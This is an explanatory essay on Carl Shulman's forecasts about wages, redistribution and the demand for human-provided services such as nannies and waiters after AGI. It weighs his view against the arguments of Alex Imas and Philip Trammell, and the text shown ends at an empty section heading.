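# Carl Shulman on demand for human-provided services after AGI

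## Human work and wages in Shulman's account of AGI

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who has spent about twenty years studying how cheap AI that can do everything people do would affect economies and governments. He studied philosophy at Toronto and Harvard and law at New York University. In 2023 he was advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and held a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described his picture of the economy in two long interviews. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published one in two parts in June 2023. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, conducted the other, which runs about four hours and was published in June 2024 as *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.

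Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions, but the one that matters for jobs is AI that, with robots, can do every human job at least as well as people do. Employers would then have little reason to hire people for quality or cost, but customers might still want them, as some diners would rather have a human waiter. A human-provided service is one that buyers value partly because a human performs it, and the extra they pay for that reason is the human premium, or authenticity premium.

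A wage is what a worker earns for an hour or a year of work, measured in what it can buy. The labour share is the fraction of all income that goes to wages. Wages can rise while the labour share falls, and a good deal of confusion about life after AGI comes from conflating the two. Suppose 100 workers live in an economy that produces $10 million a year, of which $6 million goes to wages. Each worker earns $60,000, and the labour share is 60%. If machines then raise output to $1 billion, prices stay the same and total wages rise to $60 million, each worker earns $600,000, ten times as much as before, but the labour share drops to 6%. The other $940 million goes to the owners of the machines, companies and land. Shulman told Patel that wages currently make up between $50 trillion and $70 trillion of a world economy of about $100 trillion.

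Under the Baumol effect, sectors whose productivity lags take a growing share of spending because other sectors' goods get cheaper. In 1800, for example, people spent most of their income on food. Farms are now so productive that people spend little of their income on food and a much larger share on health care and education, where productivity has grown slowly. If human-provided services were the one thing that machines could not make cheaper, spending might shift towards them in the same way.

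### From office work to robot factories

In Shulman's 2023 account, AI takes over thinking work first because better software can run immediately on every chip that companies already own, whereas a better chip design helps only chips made afterward, and robots have to be manufactured. The financial incentive is also strong. Skilled people in rich countries often earn $100 an hour, so a chip that cost tens of thousands of dollars and did the same work around the clock would earn back its price in a few weeks.

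At this stage the AIs lack bodies. Manufacturers build hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and the better ones cost about $50,000. Shulman thinks hands are probably the scarcest part. Robot hands are made in very small runs, partly because nobody has had software good enough to control them. Several billion people already have hands, so for a while people serve as the AI's "hands and feet". A worker with no training in the job wears a headset connected to a smartphone. The AI watches and listens through it and talks the worker through each movement with more skill than any human coach.

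Shulman's estimate of the gain combines an increase in manual labour with an increase in skill. He guesses that physical hand motion makes up something like 10% of work today, since even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. If AI does the looking and deciding, and office workers move to manual tasks, a rich country can use roughly ten times as much manual labour. AI coaching also supplies the skill that poor countries are short of. Mean income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earn more than $100,000, and he thinks coaching could raise the typical worker's productivity five or ten times. He calls this a naive view because it ignores the time needed to build tools for all these newly capable people.

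These figures measure productivity. Wages would also rise if employers had to compete for manual workers, which seems likely while robots are scarce. But the gains would be uneven, a point Shulman does not dwell on. He notes that most of what employers now spend on wages pays for education and skill, and relatively little pays for physical labor. A bricklayer in a poor country stands to gain a great deal from expert AI guidance, while an accountant whose expertise has become nearly free would have only physical labor left to sell, like everyone else.

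The boom in manual work then ends, because people are mostly building robots. Shulman estimates that the car industry, which makes over 60 million vehicles a year and takes in more than $2 trillion, could make about a billion human-sized robots a year if it converted to robots and produced the same mass of machinery. At a tonne and a half per car, 60 million cars weigh 90 million tonnes, which is enough for a billion robots of 90 kilograms each. As a precedent, he cites the Second World War, when American industry converted to military production within several years without superhuman managers. High-end robots cost somewhat more per kilogram than cars, but he expects that eliminating most of the wage bill would help cover the difference. An industry ten times that size would make 10 billion robots a year and still be only about a third as large as today's whole economy.

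Shulman concludes that within a year robots would produce more than all human physical labour, and that their number would then double every few months. A factory normally pays for itself over about ten years. If the whole industrial system is to double in one year, the factory must pay for itself in that year, which raises the capital cost of each robot about tenfold. Shulman expects mass production, better designs and no longer paying people for mental work to cut costs at least tenfold, so a $50,000 machine might need only $5,000 of inputs at present prices. This roughly offsets the higher capital cost. A factory worker can earn $50,000 a year, and a robot that matched the best workers and worked around the clock might do work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Shulman argues that once there are about as many robots as people, and the robots work day and night, human labour is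 no longer valuable "as hands and legs".

On those numbers, well-paid manual work might last a year or two. The estimate of a billion robots needs the most caution. It matches robots to cars by weight, which assumes a kilogram of fingers and actuators is as easy to make as a kilogram of door panel, but Shulman himself says hands are relatively expensive. If capable hands stayed hard to make for a decade, well-paid manual work would last about that long. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that if nobody could ever build good robots, every human worker would eventually do physical work under an AI's direction. In his account, robots eliminate the remaining value of human labour, and slower progress in robotics would only delay this.

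Shulman raised comparative advantage with Patel and rejected it as a reason to expect humans to keep working in industry. Economists commonly argue that even someone who is worse at every task can gain by specialising in whatever they are least bad at, so there should always be something worth paying a human to do. Shulman's objection is that employing people has costs even at a wage of zero. They need air, shed skin cells in clean rooms, and tie up tools, space and materials that robots would use more productively. He compares hiring a human to letting a gorilla loose in a china shop because it has learned to pick up a box for a banana, despite the risk to the china.

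That seems right about factories. But the reply depends on a person being a worse way to get the work done, so it is much weaker where the customer is paying to have a person do it.

### Income when wages no longer matter

A year later, Wiblin asked whether people without savings would become an underclass if they couldn't do anything useful at a price worth paying. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he was not worried about this, citing redistribution rather than jobs. Governments already redistribute a noticeable part of what their countries produce, and in some places government spending comes to half of GDP. If output grows a hundredfold and the fraction redistributed stays the same, a benefit worth $10,000 a year becomes worth $1 million.

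Shulman also considers increases much larger than a hundredfold. He estimates that capturing 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide about a million watts per person. The human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers were as efficient as brains, that power could run 50,000 brains' worth of AI for each person. At $100 an hour, working around the clock all year, each of these would do nearly $1 million of work annually, or roughly $50 billion per person. That figure uses today's prices, which would not hold once skilled thinking became so plentiful. He expects the price of an hour of a lawyer's time to fall by a factor of tens of thousands or more relative to a piece of toast.

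Shulman also thinks redistribution would become easier. High taxes on wages and investment discourage work and saving, which leaves less to redistribute. But if industry has expanded until only natural resources limit it, a government can auction the use of land, sunlight and minerals at the market rate and do little economic harm, because charging for sunlight doesn't reduce its supply.

In his best-known numbers on wages, Shulman supposes that wages have risen so much that the typical person can earn $500,000 a year, while an equal division of the revenue from land and natural resources would bring that person $100 million. He thinks voters in a democracy would push hard for the $100 million and that it "would not be a close call". The numbers are hypothetical, and he does not derive them. A wage of $500,000 is fifty times the world mean income he gave Patel, so he allows that human work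 could pay far better than it does now. With the resource revenue shared out, that wage would still make up only half of one percent of the person's income. He also allows for mass unemployment, but his argument holds equally well if everyone who wants a job has one and the pay is "pathetic by comparison" with what redistribution could provide.

Some countries have far more land per person than others. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Canada and Australia have two or three. In response to this disparity, Shulman says that most of the Earth's untapped resources lie outside any state's territory, largely in international waters, and that the real limit on industry may be the heat it gives off, which is a global problem like climate change. States could divide heat quotas by population, but in the same interview he worries that a country with a lead in AI might send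 out its robots and take the oceans and outer space for itself. Sharing these resources would therefore depend on states agreeing to treaties before that happened.

His larger worry is about dictatorships. Norway and Alaska spread their oil money fairly widely, while elsewhere a narrow elite steals most of it. Conscience and foreign pressure restrain dictators today, but so does their need for people to serve in the army and security services, work and pay taxes. Once machines do all of that, a ruler could impoverish, torture or murder the population with few practical consequences for himself. Emigration offers some protection, since even a nasty regime loses little by letting people leave. Wiblin added that 1% of world output, shared fairly evenly, might be enough to keep everyone in luxury. If so, the powerful would need only a little charity to maintain living standards, though this offers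 little reassurance about torture.

Shulman had described the mechanism in the second part of his interview with Patel. When most people oppose a government, soldiers and police drawn from among them are less likely to fire on protesters, and the regime has to keep its forces loyal. Whoever trains an AI army might be able to choose its loyalties. On this view, people who lose their jobs to machines would also lose some political leverage, and the redistribution meant to replace their pay depends on that leverage.

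In the same conversation, Shulman discusses a problem the redistribution plan would face even under a well-meaning government. Suppose a basic income, funded by taxes on natural resources, went in equal amounts to every mind above a certain complexity. AIs can copy themselves almost instantly, and anyone could make more of them. Since each copy would draw the payment, the amount per mind would fall until it barely covered the cost of running one more, and nobody would get $100 million. Shulman mentions possible remedies, such as requiring anyone who creates a child or an AI to first provide it with a minimum of resources, and he leaves the choice between them to politics.

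### Customers who want a human

In the 2023 interview, neither Shulman nor Patel mentions buyers who would prefer to have a person do the work. The closest they come is the example of the gorilla in the china shop, but that concerns production, where the buyer neither knows nor cares who did the work.

In June 2024, 80,000 Hours asked Shulman what people would spend their money on. He said spending would shift towards whatever scales up least, which is the Baumol effect. He named housing, medicine and safety, and added that things involving human beings would not get "overwhelmingly cheap". This is not clearly a forecast that human services will do well, because he went straight on to population growth and how many people the available resources could support, and did not mention waiters or nurses there. He also did not say what kind of job would pay the $500,000 in his hypothetical. With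 machines doing every task better for next to nothing, the salary might reflect a premium for having a human do the work, but he does not suggest this.

Shulman directly addresses the preference for human workers near the end of the discussion of economists' objections, almost three hours in. He lists it as another argument against his forecast of explosive growth and answers it with the example of a robot nanny.

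## Why Shulman expects little demand for human-provided services

Shulman forecasts explosive growth, which usually means output growing by 30% or more a year. He says the vast majority of economists doubt this, and he thinks their main objections are versions of the Baumol effect, in which whatever AI can't speed up holds back total growth. The supposed bottleneck is often something like marketing or management, which AGI could do because people can. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that several capable economists had made this kind of objection while implicitly picturing an AI that fails at many jobs.

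A preference for human workers is harder to dismiss, because it could survive even if machines were better at everything. Shulman compares it to the demand for organic food. He uses the examples of a robot nanny and billionaire waiters to address how much human service people would buy, and arithmetic about spending to address whether the economy could still grow enormously if they bought a lot.

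### The robot nanny

Some people think no parent would ever want a robot nanny. Shulman responds by going through what parents want from a nanny.

Parents want someone available to care for their child, and a robot could give the child individual attention day and night. Shulman notes that one-to-one tutoring is among the best-measured ways to improve school results. Human care around the clock takes a team, whose members have to keep each other informed and who each know the child less well than a single carer would. Parents also want someone good at the job. Nannies and teachers vary a lot, and most families would do much better with the best in the world than with a typical one. Shulman expects the robot to beat even the best, because it would be funnier, understand the child better and draw on data from millions of other children.

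Parents could also trust the robot never to abuse the child or get lazy when they left the room, and it could forget anything the family wanted to keep private. It could provide excellent medical care in an emergency, and parents could adjust how much the child bonded with it rather than with them. All this would cost almost nothing compared with a person's time. Shulman thinks the only remaining reason to hire a human would be a pure preference for humans, unrelated to how well they do the job.

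Shulman suspects that people who rule out robot nannies are mostly picturing today's machines. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested a similar idea with 2,357 American adults, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes. Participants rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first considering current AI and then imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations that the public supported automating rose from 30% to 58%, which suggests that much of the resistance is about quality. But Shulman's example is one of the hardest for his view, because childcare was among the few occupations, along with the clergy and therapy, where better and cheaper AI made no difference. Many respondents thought using AI in these jobs was wrong.

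Still, the participants were judging whether AI should do a job, with no child to look after and no bill to pay. Three other surveys, one of adults in general and two of parents, point in both directions:

- In late 2025 the technology company Hexagon surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. According to Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), 71% wanted a human to care for the sick, the elderly or children, and 12% would choose a robot. Hexagon's definition of a robot included machines that need human guidance, which is far from Shulman's nanny.
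- IEEE (2020), the engineers' association, asked 2,000 parents in five countries about robot nannies during the pandemic. If they had the means, 66% would get one to mind the children while they worked from home. Far fewer Americans (37%) would trust one while they were out, compared with 80% of Chinese parents.
- The British standards body BSI surveyed 1,000 parents for BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026). Over half would let children use AI toys or devices unsupervised, although 65% worried that the toys could replace real friendships.

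Some parents already say they would want one, though I would not read much into any single figure here.

Shulman's case is weaker where the buyer doesn't care about the result. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by two researchers at Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends, gives the example of chess. Computers play better than any person, yet top players still make money from tournaments, because people want to watch humans play rather than find out the best move. Shulman, who recommends the review in the interview, claims only that most of the examples he hears fail. Chess could therefore be an exception, as could the rest of what the economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of a product's value.

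### An hour worked for every hour bought

Some parents might still insist on a human nanny. Shulman points out that if incomes are roughly equal, you would have to work about an hour to pay for an hour of someone else's time. To have a human nanny day and night, you would have to work day and night, perhaps minding a stranger's children. Few people would want to do that when a robot could give their own children better care almost for free.

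Wiblin adds that everyone in this scenario would be rich and have better ways to spend free time than anyone has today, so they would have little reason to give that up to do a bad job of looking after another rich person's child. Shulman imagines Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk taking turns as waiters at each other's dinners because they love having a billionaire waiter, which is not how real billionaires spend their fortunes.

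This limits how many hours people work, but not their hourly wage. Take two parents who each receive $100 million a year from natural resources, as in Shulman's hypothetical, and who mind each other's children for one hour a week. At $50,000 an hour, each earns $2.6 million a year and pays the other the same amount. At $500,000 an hour, each earns and pays $26 million. Wages make up 2.5% of their income at the lower rate and 21% at the higher, yet the parents work the same hours and can buy the same things from everyone else. At any price, the swap is worthwhile only if each parent values an hour of human care more than an hour of free time.

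Better leisure may push wages up. Someone who loves their free time will want a lot of money to give up an evening, so Wiblin's point suggests that human waiters would be fewer and more expensive. How much people ask for also depends on whether they enjoy the work. A keen amateur cook might feed twelve guests for fun, but minding a stranger's child at four in the morning is a sacrifice.

The billionaires are weaker evidence than they seem. A billionaire who wants a human waiter today can hire one for an ordinary wage, so we can infer little from the absence of billionaire waiters about what happens when every available human is rich. In an exchange on Alex Imas's Substack, the economist Philip Trammell argued more broadly that today's billionaires' purchases are a poor guide to what a much richer society would buy. He compared this inference to predicting how much an American on $40,000 spends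 on the "human touch" from the budget of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income.

One performer can also serve thousands of people at once, which nannies, waiters and therapists can't do. If everyone went to a concert every week, with 5,000 people in each audience, only one person in 5,000 would have to give a weekly solo concert. This almost eliminates the hour-for-hour exchange that makes the nanny so expensive. Audience members would still have to spend their own time at the concert, and Trammell thinks competition for that time will hurt human services.

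Unequal wealth also weakens Shulman's argument, because very wealthy people can buy other people's hours without working themselves. The history of domestic service fits this. In *How exceptional is the USA?*, Ruth Milkman (2025) writes that paid domestic work shrank as a share of American employment from the 1930s to the mid-1970s, while incomes were becoming more equal. Some commentators thought the occupation was dying out. Then inequality rose, and domestic workers' share of female employment doubled between 1980 and 2012. Milkman also cites Merita Jokela's study of 74 countries, in which income inequality predicted the prevalence of paid domestic work better than any other factor examined.

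These households hired people when no machine could do the work, so we can't infer from this history how many of them would have turned down a good robot. The history still supports Shulman's view that equality makes personal service scarce. His condition "if incomes are relatively equal" is therefore important, and meeting it depends on the redistribution he hopes for. If a small elite kept most of the wealth, it could afford as many human servants as it liked.

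### From 1% to 99% of spending

Shulman also grants, for the sake of argument, that AI can't improve some sector at all and that the sector grows from 1% of the economy to 99%. This would require everything else to become vastly more abundant. If other goods have increased a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold, he says, total consumption should be up "a hundredfold or more", and perhaps a lot more, depending on how people substitute between goods.

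We can check this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 1, each good keeps its share of spending however abundant the other becomes. Below 1, spending shifts towards whatever stays scarce, as the Baumol effect requires. Economists often assume that the elasticity, σ, is the same at every level of consumption. Let X be the quantity of other goods and H the quantity of human services, both starting at 1. Real consumption is then

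C = (0.99 X^ρ + 0.01 H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If H is fixed, the ratio of spending on human services to spending on other goods starts at 1/99 and grows in proportion to X^(−ρ). To reach 99, it has to grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. If X rises 1,000-fold, ρ must be about −1.33, which makes the elasticity about 0.43, and consumption, C, rises about 32-fold. If X rises 10,000-fold, the elasticity must be about 0.50, and C rises 100-fold. In each case, C grows by the square root of the growth in X because the two sectors have swapped shares of spending.

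So "a hundredfold" is right for the larger increase and about three times too high for the smaller one. This barely weakens Shulman's case against the economists, since 32-fold growth over about 13 years would still average 30% a year. He is also right that easier substitution would mean much more growth. With an elasticity of 0.7 and 1,000 times as many other goods, consumption rises about 675-fold, but human services reach only 16% of spending.

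The starting share matters more. *Explosive growth from AI automation* suggests that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of today's economic tasks, well above Shulman's 1%. The table compares starting shares of 1% and 10%. It again assumes that the quantity of human services stays fixed and that they end up with 99% of spending. The last column gives the price of an hour of human service relative to the cost of everything people buy.

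| Starting share | Growth in other goods | Elasticity needed | Growth in real consumption | Growth in real price of human services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000-fold | 0.43 | 32-fold | 3,100-fold |
| 1% | 10,000-fold | 0.50 | 100-fold | 9,900-fold |
| 10% | 1,000-fold | 0.50 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 10% | 10,000-fold | 0.58 | 22-fold | 220-fold |

If human services start at 10% of spending, consumption grows far less than a hundredfold. Growth is also nearly over by the time they take 99% of spending. In the top row, even unlimited quantities of everything else would raise consumption only from 31.6 to 31.9 times its starting level.

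The last column makes it hard to use this arithmetic as an argument against human work. Shulman's argument is a good reply to the claim that growth will stall, but in the world it describes, people pay thousands of times more for an hour of human service. He doubts that a human-service sector would ever dominate, but his reasons have to come from the examples of the nanny and the waiters rather than this arithmetic.

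Holding the quantity of human services fixed does push their price up. If 1% of workers provide these services now and everyone else joined them, supply would rise 100-fold. With the elasticity in the table's top row and 1,000 times as many other goods, human services would take about 18% of spending, and an hour would sell for roughly 155 times its current real price. But if rich people would rather enjoy their leisure, as Wiblin expects, most of them won't provide these services, and the price will stay closer to the figures in the table.

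*Explosive growth from AI automation* uses the same kind of formula but makes machine-produced goods unlimited and lets displaced workers move into the jobs that only humans can do. With 10% of tasks reserved for humans and an elasticity of about 0.7, output rises roughly 3,000-fold. With 25% reserved and an elasticity of one third, it rises only eightfold, though the review considers both values too pessimistic. It rates a preference for human-made goods as "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. It adds that AIs might own property and spend money themselves, without caring whether a human did the work, and that energy use or military strength could grow explosively even if measured output didn't. Shulman is mainly interested in that industrial and military expansion, which doesn't depend on whether humans or machines provide services.

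Shulman illustrates the extreme case of the objection with a society where people care only about timeshares in the original Mona Lisa. AI can't make another original, and nobody would give up an hour with it for a planet-sized palace and a personal Hollywood, software industry and pharmaceutical industry. However much AI produces, nobody is better off. In the formula, the gain from AI production likewise shrinks toward zero as the elasticity approaches zero. At an elasticity of 0.1, with human services starting at 1% of spending, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise consumption by only 67%.

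Buyers accept substitutes, even for the Mona Lisa. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell puts the painting's value at about $900 million, which he says is less than *The Da Vinci Code* made in cinemas.

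## The case that people will keep paying for human work

Alex Imas expects that people who can have almost any manufactured thing will spend more of their money on human work. His opening example in *What will be scarce?* is Starbucks, which sells a standard product that machines have been able to make for years. The company automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay longer. But ceramic cups and better seats don't need a barista, and one company's change of mind is weak evidence.

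### From farms to the relational sector

In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2% are. As food got cheaper, people spent more on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers moved into those industries. Imas thinks AI will lower the price of everything machines can make, as tractors did with food. Work would then move to the relational sector, which for him includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and hotel staff as well as artists.

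The Baumol effect is part of this, but Imas relies more on income elasticity, which measures how strongly demand for something responds to income. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $2,000 of it, or 4%, in restaurants. If its income elasticity for restaurant meals is 2, doubling its income quadruples its restaurant spending to $8,000, or 8% of the new income. Goods and services with an elasticity above 1, which economists call luxuries, take a growing share of the budget as people get richer. Food at home has an elasticity well below 1.

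Imas cites a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of the historical movement between sectors to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changing prices. If that holds for AI, spending could shift towards human services even with little rise in their relative price. He also notes that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

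The household figures have the same weakness as the history of domestic service, because nobody could hire a good robot instead. A rich family that pays a tutor may want a human being or may just want good teaching, and we can't tell which from the spending.

Imas expects that the labour share may shrink, but he thinks human work will remain a substantial part of the economy because the relational sector is already large. By his count, these fields employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He is more worried about poor countries, many of which rely on producing standard goods for rich ones.

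### Wanting what others can't have

Spending on food levelled off because people got full. Imas argues that spending on human services won't do the same, drawing on the French thinker René Girard's claim that people want things largely because other people want them. Unlike the appetite for food, the pleasure of owning something that others want and can't have depends on comparison, and it doesn't wear off when everyone gets richer. Imas accepts that limits on people's time still matter. He had previously worried that AI could shrink the economy because owners would already have everything they wanted and workers would have no money to spend. A desire this hard to satisfy would at least keep the owners buying.

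Imas and Kristof Madarász tested this desire with real money in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2024). In their first experiment, 118 people in a university laboratory could use $15 they had just earned to buy a custom T-shirt. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Everyone who had bid more than that price bought a shirt for the price drawn, so nobody gained by bidding less than the shirt was worth to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from bidding. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could take part and $5 when some people couldn't, although there were enough shirts for everyone.

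A larger online experiment helps to explain why. In it, 446 people bid for an art print, knowing that one, two or three others might lose the chance to buy it. When bidders knew that these others wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average bid was $3.67 with one person at risk and 68 cents higher with three. In this group, 51% bid more as the number at risk rose, 29% bid the same and 20% bid less. When the others wanted the print less than the bidders did, bids didn't rise with the number at risk. In the last experiment, with 100 people, the prospect of excluding 40% of the group raised the median bid by 50%, from $4 to $6. Imas's essay appears to describe this experiment when it says the median "nearly doubles", which would overstate the rise.

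None of this involves a choice between human and machine work. A beach house or the only copy of an AI-made film could satisfy the same desire. Imas connects that desire to human work through a study with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints after reading how much AI had been involved in making them. People valued human-made art 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, and AI-made art 21% more. Imas and Mandel think people see anything made with AI involvement as reproducible, however few copies exist. If both kinds of print sold for $100 when there were many copies, a unique human-made print would sell for $144 and a unique AI-made one for $121. That 19% premium for human work would not cover the extra production cost if the human print cost hundreds of times as much to make. Imas's case therefore depends on the premium growing with income.

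Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni also point to uniqueness in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts* (2020). They asked 144 students to imagine either getting a tattoo or having one removed, and to choose between a person and a supervised robot that would produce identical results. On a scale from 1 (robot) to 6 (human), the average answer was 5.0 for getting a tattoo and 4.0 for removing one. In another experiment, 201 people shopping for imaginary glasses preferred human-made frames but didn't mind who made the lenses. The researchers' explanation is that people want tattoos and frames to be unusual because they use them to express who they are.

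Granulo and colleagues also offered 322 people two posters of a skull for a doctor's office, one designed by a human and the other by an algorithm. The preference for the human design was about twice as strong when the poster was for decoration as when it was for teaching patients anatomy. People cared who designed the poster even though a machine would print it either way. That is encouraging for designers but less so for overall employment, because one designer can supply millions of posters.

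Exclusivity and self-expression help explain why people want art prints and tattoos made by humans, but they are much less useful for explaining why someone would want a human nurse, and most of the jobs Imas is counting on are closer to nursing than to printmaking. The economist Daniel Susskind has a broader account, in which "preference limits" are one of the things that could leave work for people after AGI. Some of his reasons are aesthetic, as when visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the fact that a person painted the ceiling. He also cites achievement, which is why people still watch human chess, and empathy. A dying patient may want company from someone who can feel their distress as well as recognise it, which a machine could do only if it were conscious. Susskind doesn't think these limits are secure, because a machine might do a job so much better that people stop insisting on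 a human, and they could even develop a taste for machine-made work.

### What buyers do with their own money

People reliably like creative work less when they think a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which labeling the same paintings as AI-made lowered people's ratings of their beauty and worth, even when participants said they couldn't tell human and AI works apart. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, describe three studies in which listeners enjoyed and even preferred AI-generated songs until they learned that AI had made them. In the *Struggle Premium* (2026) survey, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

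People can say they prefer human work without being willing to pay more for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story and told some that a human had written it and others that an AI had. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), an AI had actually written the story in the style of the fiction writer Jason Brown, and participants received $3.50 for reading and assessing it. Those told that it was AI-written rated it significantly lower, but they spent as long reading it as the others and were willing to give up as much money and do as much work to find out how it ended.

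The evidence from an actual market is worse for human sellers. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace before and after it began to allow AI-generated images, which it labelled. They examined more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and producers. Buyers chose AI images over human ones, and the supply of human-made images fell. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, these buyers were often bloggers, or businesses that needed a picture for a pamphlet. They had little reason to care who made the picture.

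People pay a premium for human work when buying some things they want to own or wear, but little or no premium when they only want to use the product. It is harder to say how much of this premium would survive AGI. In experiments that change only the label, the work is the same, so the premium can't be for quality, and better AI wouldn't automatically remove it. But because quality doesn't vary, these experiments can't show how much of it people would give up to have a human, which is the choice in Shulman's example of the robot nanny. An experiment with a $10 or $15 budget also can't show what people would do with a hundred times their present income.

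The premium may also depend on whether people are comparing human work with AI work. In one experiment that Columbia Business School describes, a "human-made" label raised the value participants placed on art only when they saw it beside art with an AI label. If machines made nearly everything, buyers might be constantly aware of the contrast, or they might stop noticing it, as few people now notice that a machine wove their shirt. Puntoni suggests in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* that the preference for human work could get stronger as machines do more.

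### Waiters and musicians

*AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American policy research organisation, collects several historical cases in which a machine could already do a person's job. In 2013, customers at 125 Chili's restaurants began ordering and paying on tablets at their tables. Thousands of restaurants now have such tablets, and many others let people order on their phones. Yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, slightly below the peak, and the government forecasts a fall of 1% over the next decade.

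Tablets can't carry plates or notice a spilled drink, so EIG goes too far in describing the waiter's job as fully automated on paper for over a decade. Most of those 1.9 million waiters may still have jobs because restaurants need somebody to bring the food. Olive Garden is better evidence of demand for human service. Diners there can order and pay by tablet, but a waiter still comes over and offers to take the order, so the restaurant is paying a person to duplicate something the machine does. Expensive restaurants are also the least likely to use tablets, as one would expect if personal service were a luxury.

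Music is a better test because a recording can replace the sound of a live band. The player piano dates from 1895 and the phonograph is older, but bars and hotels still hire pianists, and more than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, the highest number since at least 1850. A reader replied in the comments that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times. The number of musicians per person has therefore fallen to a little over half its 1900 level.

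That objection is stronger than it looks. If musicians' pay has kept pace with everyone else's, their share of national income has also fallen by nearly half over a century in which Americans became many times richer, when a luxury's share should have grown. Imas explains the similar history of artisans by arguing that households on tight budgets bought the cheap machine-made version, and that demand for the human version returns once people are rich enough. We can't tell from two dates whether this has begun to happen in music. But live musicians are still in business after 130 years of recordings, which is also hard to explain if people only care about the sound.

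EIG expects redistribution to help because more people could afford personal trainers and fine dining. But if people have to work an hour for every hour of someone else's time, as Shulman argues, redistribution would probably raise the price of those services more than the amount people buy.

### How a mild taste could take over spending

So far, the evidence suggests a fairly modest taste for human work. Philip Trammell shows in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that a modest taste could be enough. Trammell imagines consumers whose satisfaction, u, depends on machine-made goods, K, and human work, L:

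u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can never provide more than 10 units of satisfaction, however large K becomes, and human work can never provide more than 1. People can live very well without any human work, and the first bit of it is worth only a tenth as much to them as the first bit of machine-made goods.

Prices depend on how much people value one more unit of something, rather than on how much they value all of it. One more unit of machine-made goods adds 10e^(−K) to satisfaction, and one more unit of human work adds e^(−L). Multiplying each by its quantity gives the relative amounts that people spend, so the labour share is

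L e^(−L) / (L e^(−L) + 10K e^(−K)).

The quantity of human work can't grow much, because there are only so many people. The table therefore keeps L at 1 and lets K increase.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Relative spending on machine-made goods | Relative spending on human work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
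| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between the first row and the last, machine-made goods become ten times as plentiful, but each one is worth about 8,000 times less. People already have so much that another robot-built sofa is close to worthless to them, while an hour of someone's company is worth as much as before. In the last row, human work provides only about 6% of people's satisfaction but accounts for 99% of their spending, much as diamonds cost more than water although water matters more. If the taste for human work were a hundred times weaker, the labour share would still reach 99%, but later, at K = 15.

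These are shares of consumer spending, so wages would be a smaller share of total income if the economy put much of its output into building more machines. But nobody has to care whether humans make the parts of a robot factory, so machines could build more machines as fast as Shulman expects even if consumers spent nearly all their money on human services such as concerts and waiters.

The same formula makes human work a luxury. Suppose K is 5 and L is 1 per person, and almost everyone has the same income. At the resulting prices, someone with less than about 38% of the average income would buy no human work. For someone with an income far above the average, the share spent on human work would approach five-sixths. Many standard economic models can't produce this result because they assume, for convenience, that rich and poor divide their spending in the same proportions.

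The labour share rises because people run out of uses for machine-made goods. For this to happen, the value of one more unit has to fall by more than half each time the quantity doubles. If it fell by exactly half, as it would if machine-made goods provided 10 ln K units of satisfaction, people would keep spending the same share of their money on them, and the labour share would stay at about 3.5% however many machines there were. Trammell himself doubts that people will run out of things to want from machines, and he expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run.

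## Whether human work would keep a large share of income

Trammell's doubts are about what else people could do with their money and time once machines had made them rich. He explains them in the rest of his Forethought essay and argued about them with Imas in the comments on Imas's Substack and on Patel's podcast in June 2026. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch, and Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Their forecasts are closer than their argument suggests, because Imas allows for some fall in the labour share, while Trammell is talking about the very long run and gives no dates. If the labour share fell from 60% to 20% over a century and kept falling, both forecasts could look right for a long time.

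### Other scarce goods

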